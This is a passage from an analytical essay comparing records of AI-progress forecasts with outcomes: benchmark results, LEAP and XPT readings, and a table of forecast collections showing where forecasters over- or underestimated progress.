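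The programming miss looks severe because the median expert did not expect 33% until the end of 2030, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. However, a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. When the experts made their forecasts, each of the top four models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five, or 33%. The experts' forecast of 14% equals about two problems, so they missed by about three.

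A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time, if its results on each problem were independent. The forecast was also for the best score among all models tested, so each extra model adds another chance of a lucky result. With five such models, at least one would solve five or more problems about 22% of the time. The forecast was probably too low, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

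The third forecast was nearly overtaken before the survey closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave respondents a starting figure of 1.5 hours. METR published the result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos three days before the last responses came in. The result already exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours for the end of the year. The superforecasters' median was only slightly higher, at 3.5 hours.

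All three readings suggest that experts underestimated AI progress, but none could have suggested an overestimate before its deadline. Armstrong and Sotala had the reverse problem in 2012, when they could settle only the overestimates. The forecasts for the end of 2026 will be the first fair test of LEAP.

### The collections side by side

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is at the opposite extreme from LEAP. The website grades what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled 5 of 11, with one hit (Olympiad gold) and four misses, all of them overestimates of AI. One of the misses is Sam Altman's remark about AI agents joining the workforce in 2025. His wording was hedged enough that it could be graded a hit instead, which would raise the hit rate from 20% to 40%.

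| Collection | Size | How the forecasts were chosen | Grader | Baseline | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sotala | 95 dates, most not due | Published statements in a database | None needed for dates that had passed | None | Too early, necessarily |
| 2016 survey of researchers | 32 | Survey designers, in advance | Levermore | 50%, or a constant rate | Too slow on text and code, too fast on games and robots |
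| Metaculus | 152 | All resolved questions in four categories | Metaculus | 50%, or an even spread | Not measured |
| Open Philanthropy | 69 of 111 | Commissioned in advance | Metaculus, analysed by Open Philanthropy | Even spread | Too low on benchmarks, too high on hardware and papers |
| Steinhardt, first year | 4 | Commissioned in advance | Steinhardt | None | Too low on three, too high on one |
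| XPT | 38 of 172, on all subjects | Set in advance, then resolved by mid-2025 | Forecasting Research Institute | "No change" and trend | Too low on four AI questions, too high on climate technology |
| AI Digest survey | 10 scored | Set in advance | The organisers | "No change", for some | Mostly close on benchmarks, too low on revenue |
| LEAP | 3 early readings | Set in advance, read early | Forecasting Research Institute, provisionally | None | Too low so far |
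| *AI 2027*, February 2026 | 15 numerical | From the scenario | Its own authors | The scenario's pace | Too fast |
| State of AI Report | 69 | Its authors' yearly picks | Its own authors | None | Not measured |
| *2025 in AI predictions* | 12 | What Taylor found | Taylor | None | Too high in nine of the ten judged false |
| AI Forecast Ledger | 5 of 11 | The "loudest" predictions | The website | None | Too high in four |

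The records are most consistent on language models' benchmark scores, which forecasters underestimated in Steinhardt's first year, in the XPT and in LEAP's early readings. The Open Philanthropy tournament showed the same pattern for benchmarks in general. The AI Digest survey fits less well, because its medians were mostly close, and Epoch AI singled out only the hacking benchmark as a clear underestimate. The records also overlap, since Steinhardt's forecasters and the XPT's were both asked about MATH and MMLU, and the same improvement in language models raised nearly every score. They therefore provide fewer independent confirmations than the table suggests.

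The collections conflict most between solicited forecasts and volunteered predictions. Groups answering a fixed list of questions tended to underestimate benchmark results, while public figures in Taylor's list and the AI Forecast Ledger mostly overestimated AI. Selection could explain nearly all of this difference, since bold predictions are the ones that people publish and collectors notice. Both results can be true of the same year because the most quoted forecasters may expect more progress than typical ones.

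Selection may also have exaggerated the experts' lead over superforecasters in the XPT. Both groups answered the same four questions, but questions on which progress turned out to be fast favour whichever group expected more progress. A fair comparison would include every AI question in the tournament, particularly any on which progress was slower than expected.

Differences within a collection are harder to explain away. In Open Philanthropy's tournament, every question had the same crowd, rules and prizes, and the categories were fixed before anyone knew the answers, yet the crowd erred in opposite directions on benchmarks and hardware. Selection can't easily explain the opposite errors on text and robots in the 2016 survey either, because Levermore scored all 32 milestones. Steinhardt's forecasters underestimated language models and slightly overestimated models' resistance to altered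 images. The survey's groupings were made after the results were known, and Steinhardt's forecasts covered only four benchmarks. Still, all three collections had different forecasters and contain errors in both directions, and in each the direction depended on what the question measured.
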